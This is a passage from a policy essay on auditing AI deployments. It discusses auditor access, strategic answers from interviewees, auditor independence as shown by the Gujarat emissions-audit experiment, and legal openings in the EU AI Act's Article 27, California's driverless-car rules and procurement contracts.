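For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who work in New York's audit market. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Besides data, an auditor of a whole deployment probably needs at least the right to choose whom to interview, to speak to them without a manager present, and to see the incident log. If the organisation refuses, the auditor should publish the refusal along with the grid's empty cells, so that readers do not take the missing entries as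 a sign that the deployment is safe.

Interviewees also have reasons to give strategic answers. Once people know that an audit records values, every organisation will say it puts safety first. Recording practice separately partly guards against this, since Waymo's five weeks without freeway rides are better evidence of its values than any mission statement. Auditors can also put the same question to both sides before the two can confer. For instance, Waymo reported in *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) that it had "closely collaborated with safety officials". An auditor could ask the officials what they had requested and not received.

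People with little power can also answer strategically. A nurse who wants an alert removed may overstate how often it is wrong, and a road worker may say nothing for fear of losing shifts. Anonymity makes it safer for the road worker to speak but can make the nurse more likely to exaggerate, so auditors should check claims about frequency against the logs.

The organisation under audit usually pays the auditor, who therefore has an incentive to report favourably in order to be hired again. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly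 chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the payment. It also concerned a quantity that a second person could re-measure. No one can do that with a dissonance over values, so the independence of whoever records it matters more.

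The interviews that precede the STPA might take only about three working weeks. This is a guess that assumes three interviews with each of six actors and six hours per interview, including preparation and notes, for a total of 108 hours. Road crews, patients and claimants should be paid for their time, since everyone else taking part will be on a salary.

### Openings in the law

Among existing requirements, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a place for such an audit. It requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm those people, how humans will oversee the system,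 and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

Steps one to three of the procedure would help a deployer list the affected people, and the STPA scenarios would help it describe the harms and oversight. The Act does not require a deployer to hire an outside auditor, and it encourages consulting affected groups without making this a firm duty, so a deployer could comply without doing either. Article 27 would probably cover the benefits agency's fraud tool, but it would not cover a sepsis alert that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

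The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start of this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, with 2 December 2027 as the latest start for uses such as benefits and credit scoring. A deployer should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

California's new rules for driverless cars offer a more specific opportunity for an audit. A company that applies for a permit must prepare a structured safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. Every year it must also update its plan for dealing with first responders, and the audit could be repeated then. The DMV could ask for evidence that road crews and patrol officers helped write the scenarios. The rules also let the department restrict where a company's cars may drive, so it could respond to a bad audit with less than the full suspension it imposed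 on Cruise. It restricted Waymo this way, and Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

New York City would have to enforce its law's existing requirements, and then amend the law, before it could require anything similar. Elsewhere, a contract is probably the quickest route. A hospital buying a sepsis alert can make the vendor's cooperation with an audit a condition of the sale, since its bargaining power is greatest just before it signs.
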